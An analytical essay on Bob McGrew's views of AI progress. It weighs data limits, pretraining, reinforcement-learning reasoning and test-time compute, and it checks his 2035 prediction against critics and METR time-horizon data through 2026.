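So far, changes to the data have improved training efficiency more than changes to the model have. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that from 2019 to 2025, better models multiplied efficiency by 3.7 and better data multiplied it by 12. But they scored their small models on easy question-and-answer tests, which would miss most of what McGrew wanted from a new architecture.

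### The data wall

Their result matters more for McGrew's other limit, data. In the opening clip of his January 2025 interview, on VoiceTube, he says the field is "reaching that bottleneck for pre-training and data". Ord suspects that data is one reason each tenfold increase has become less useful, since laboratories have already trained on all the books and what remains is closer to Reddit comments. Optimists answer that data shouldn't run short until after 2026, and that laboratories can then train on the same text several times.

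Patel and Han's figures suggest that a company can make a lot of progress without finding new text. Over six years, better cleaning, filtering and selection of data helped as much as a twelvefold increase in compute, at least at small scale. Losses also fell in 2026, so no data wall had stopped OpenAI or Anthropic by November, though both companies measure loss on code, where a shortage of good books might hardly show up. McGrew had said that anyone who kept using the old techniques faced the wall, and by 2026 neither company was still relying on them.

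## How does he weigh pretraining, post-training and reasoning on the way to AGI?

McGrew puts reasoning first for 2025 and treats pretraining as its foundation. He doesn't count post-training, in his narrow sense of the term, among the things that make a model more intelligent. He also thinks the field already has the ideas it needs to reach AGI and now has to scale them.

### The case for reasoning

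McGrew's most practical argument is that longer thinking needs no new data centre. Going from one second of thinking to 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, multiplies the compute by 10,000. In pretraining, the same increase spans two full generations, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. By his rule that each extra nine of reliability takes ten times the compute, it would also raise an agent's reliability from 90% to 99.999%. McGrew himself links longer thinking to reliability in the VoiceTube interview, where he says laboratories used to get tenfold increases only by training bigger models.

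More thinking time helps only if the model uses it well. According to the Wallstreetcn transcript, o1 spent between half a minute and several minutes on tasks that GPT-4 finished in seconds. McGrew saw no reason in principle why the same method couldn't extend to hours or days, though he expected it to be very hard to scale.

He also argues that a new technique usually has an overhang, meaning room for quick gains because nobody has yet applied the available compute, data and known improvements to it. His example is the step from o1-preview in September 2024 to o3 in April 2025. He told Sequoia Capital that the biggest difference was that o3 could use tools, such as web search, during its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers already wanted this while they were training o1, and it took them about six months to build and release it, or closer to seven going by the release dates. Google, DeepSeek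 and Anthropic produced their own reasoning models within a few months of OpenAI's.

Tool use was not the only change, however. Ord estimates that o3 also had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which cost OpenAI very little because the starting amount was so small. His arithmetic shows how an overhang in compute gets used up:

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
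|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |

The first tenfold increases in reinforcement learning add little to total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a point xAI suggested it had reached with Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, scaling reasoning requires new data centres, as scaling pretraining does.

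McGrew also says OpenAI expected reasoning to be more powerful than pretraining because people rarely write out their thinking, and a model that learns its own way of thinking doesn't depend on written examples.

Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, recalls much the same motive in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He says many of his colleagues began working on reasoning because they wanted to learn more from limited data, but they felt they had "tons and tons of compute" and would run out of data first. This is hard to reconcile with McGrew's claim in December 2024 that progress in pretraining had to wait for more machines.

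### Was o1 a hundredfold jump?

McGrew's boldest claim about reasoning was that o1 represented a hundred times GPT-4's compute. He referred to various metrics but named none and gave no measurement.

McGrew can't have meant that o1 used a hundred times the compute in training, because o1 predicts text no better than GPT-4o and Ord puts the extra training compute for the earliest reasoning models at around 1%. He may have meant thinking time, since five minutes is a hundred times as long as three seconds. Or he may have meant that o1 performed as well as a model pretrained with a hundred times the compute would have. That reading is the most interesting because it would justify calling o1 the next generation.

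On that reading, a factor of a hundred looks high. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly ten times. The capability index from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI gives a larger figure. If GPT-4.5's 10-point lead over GPT-4o took ten times the compute, o1's 15.5-point lead would take about 35 times. (GPT-4.5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, which would lower the 35.) Still, even a tenfold gain matches what OpenAI got from all of GPT-4.5's extra pretraining, and reasoning achieved it at a tiny fraction of the training cost.

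### Thin and thick problems

When one of Sequoia's hosts asked what was left to do in post-training, McGrew distinguished the problem of intelligence, which he called "thin", from that of personality, which he called "thick". He said that more compute produces more intelligence, which carries over between subjects, so training a model on mathematics also improves its legal reasoning. Personality takes a lot of human thought about how an agent should behave, and turning that description into an appealing character is then a hard research problem. He compared the process to what a person learns over many years of dealing with other people.

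A new data centre doesn't help much with this work. He names Joanne Jang of OpenAI and Amanda Askell of Anthropic as people who do it well, and says such people tend to be product managers or to have a deep understanding of human nature.

The distinction explains why post-training has no place in his account of scaling, but the claim that intelligence is thin needs some qualification, because pretraining and reasoning improve partly different things. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right and o1 got 47%, although o1 was better at most problems. Brown explains that a person without web access either knows somebody's date of birth or doesn't, and thinking for longer won't produce it.

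It's also uncertain how far skill in mathematics and programming carries over to work that nobody can grade automatically. As evidence that it does, Brown cites Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. It became popular even though there is no simple test for a good report, and McGrew said he used it about five times a week. METR found evidence against this when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Legal reasoning, McGrew's own example, lies somewhere between a proof and a philosophical argument, so skill may well carry over to it but not widely enough to support his general claim.

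### The three legs

Sequoia's Stephanie Zhan opened the interview by calling pretraining, post-training and reasoning a "trifecta", and some summaries have since listed those as McGrew's three ingredients of AGI. His own list is different. When Zhan asked whether the stool had any more legs, he said it did not, and named the concepts that he expects people in 2035 to look back on as fundamental:

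- language models built on transformers
- scaling up the pretraining of those models
- reasoning

He added that multimodality, the ability to handle images, sound and video as well as text, would run through all three. He predicted that by 2035 the field would have found no new fundamental trend beyond these. He called this potentially controversial and said he rather hoped to be wrong, because that would be more fun.

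He had been moving towards this position for six months. In December 2024 he said that reasoning was the last fundamental challenge on the way to human-level intelligence, and that only scaling remained, which he called a problem of systems, hardware, optimisation and data. In the translated transcript he lists pretraining, "failure modes" and reasoning as the things to solve, but "failure modes" is almost certainly a garbled "multimodal", which he includes in a similar list later in the interview. In January he said that the inventive work of getting from nothing to something that scales no longer mattered for language models.

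None of this commits him to a date for AGI, and he doubts that there will be a moment when it arrives. He expects people to automate one task after another until they ride to the office in self-driving cars, command an army of AIs and find it all a bit boring.

His evidence for the 2035 prediction is that a similar one came true. In 2020, he says, the people who had just trained GPT-3 could see that they needed more pretraining, more multimodality leading to a model that could operate a computer, and some way to use test-time compute. Two colleagues worked on computer use together at OpenAI before the group that founded Anthropic left. One went to Anthropic, the other stayed, and both companies released computer-use products years later.

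This is a good record, but it is one success, recalled afterwards by someone who was part of it. It also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. In 2020 his colleagues wanted models to think but did not know how to make them do it, so their list lacked a method, and finding one took a new idea. Someone looking at the models of 2025 could have made a similar list that also lacked a necessary method.

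### How far can longer thinking go?

Brown agrees with McGrew that reasoning is important but is more explicit that it depends on pretraining. He thinks reasoning would have achieved almost nothing on top of GPT-2, just as a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years and still not be able to play it. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* cites open-source work in which reinforcement learning was much more effective on models with more pretraining compute. If so, each method increases the value of the other, and a laboratory that neglects pretraining for long enough will gain less from reasoning.

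He also sees two limits on longer thinking, cost and time. Brown notes in his Stanford slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, which left plenty of room to spend more. Ten thousand times a penny is $100, which is reasonable for a hard piece of engineering but far too much for a recipe. Another factor of 10,000 brings the price to $1 million.

Time becomes a limit just as quickly. If a model's thinking time grew from three hours by another factor of 10,000, it would exceed three years. Research slows down well before that, because testing a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks, and researchers often need the result before they can plan the next experiment. Brown told Latent Space that this was probably the strongest case for expecting AI progress to take a long time. It also undermines McGrew's contrast between six-month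 improvements in reasoning and pretraining runs delayed for years by construction.

McGrew's best reply is Brown's own point that newer models get more done with the same amount of thinking. A company can also run many chains of thought side by side, which saves time but requires more machines at once.

### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

Ord accepts that reasoning models improved a great deal, but argues that training them is a poor way to turn compute into intelligence. He cites two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. Multiplying thinking time by 100 raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning by 100 raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

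Ord then converts this into GPT generations, each a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Two published estimates suggest that one generation improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking time. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking time does, it must grow a millionfold to match one generation. Ord thinks laboratories had already increased it by about that much by October 2025, while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply those total costs by a million, which nobody can afford. Reinforcement learning needs so much more compute, he says, partly because it yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining, which gives the model something to learn from at every token.

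He attributes most of the benefit to longer answers. In one early case, the reasoning model wrote chains of thought about 30 times as long as the base model's, and the extra length contributed much more than the improvement at a fixed length. OpenAI seems to agree, since *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that the company attributes most of its o-series gains to longer chains of thought.

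The obvious response is that training has to produce the ability to use a long chain of thought, which Brown's pigeon lacks however long it has to think. McGrew describes training and thinking time as one process, in which reinforcement learning makes the chain longer and more coherent so that more compute can go into the answer. On that view, it makes little sense to credit the length of the chain and not the training. The slopes are also less certain than the arithmetic suggests. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and a better training method could make the line steeper, though Ord finds the same pattern in later comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5.

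His point about money is harder to rebut. A company pays to train a model once, but if the model needs 30 times as many tokens per answer, the company pays about 30 times as much for every answer it sells.

### Is a fundamental idea still missing?

Some of McGrew's former colleagues reject the 2035 prediction itself. Sutskever, who announced a new age of research in November 2025, thinks today's models generalise far worse than people do. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less distinguished career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. If that is right, the intelligence that laboratories now produce is much less thin than McGrew believes, and more of the same training won't fix the poor generalisation.

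Jerry Tworek's disagreement may be more telling, because he stayed at OpenAI for about a year after McGrew left, saw newer ideas in reasoning than McGrew did, and still concluded that something else was needed. He had led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models, and in 2026 he founded Core Automation to look for new methods, including ways for a model to keep learning from experience after release.

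Both men run young companies with far less compute than OpenAI, and such companies have little reason to exist unless the established recipe is incomplete. The results of 2026 are a better reply to them. As far as outsiders can tell, the models that produced OpenAI's first groundbreaking mathematics combined a transformer, much better pretraining and reasoning, the same three elements McGrew names. But computers can check answers more easily in mathematics than in other fields, so these results don't settle Sutskever's worry about the rest.

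The prediction also has no agreed test. McGrew could call a model that keeps learning after release a refinement of the transformer. But he would have trouble doing so consistently, because he counts reasoning as fundamental even though it combined language models with reinforcement learning, both of which OpenAI was using before 2020. By that standard, one successful method of continual learning before 2035 would prove him wrong.

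### Did the gains slow down?

McGrew told Sequoia in June 2025 that the step after tool use would be much less obvious. He also said progress in reasoning would keep slowing as the overhang disappeared, but gave no date. A few months later, Transformer reported that the easy gains were already harder to reach, and cited Epoch AI's view that compute for post-training, including reasoning, could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. A slowdown should therefore have begun to show by late 2026.

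METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of whether progress slowed. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If compute grows at a steady exponential rate and returns are log-linear, the horizon should keep doubling at regular intervals, and a slowdown would lengthen those intervals.

The intervals have not lengthened. The time horizon roughly tripled each year before 2024, and by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*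 (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

However, benchmarks may overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that estimates based on METR's work are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's real tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those estimates implied.

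Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how much reasoning contributed, because laboratories don't publish how much of each gain comes from each stage of training. AI itself now contributes to the gains too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR had unusual access for that work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers.

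There is one hint that McGrew may have been right about reasoning even though overall progress did not slow. OpenAI's pretraining loss dropped sharply in 2026, but broad indexes of capability did not start rising faster to match. If pretraining was contributing much more and overall progress was no faster, something else was probably contributing less, and reasoning is the obvious candidate. That would also fit a post by McGrew, quoted by Axios (2025) after GPT-4.5's release, in which he expected pretraining to become worthwhile again once reasoning's easy gains had gone.
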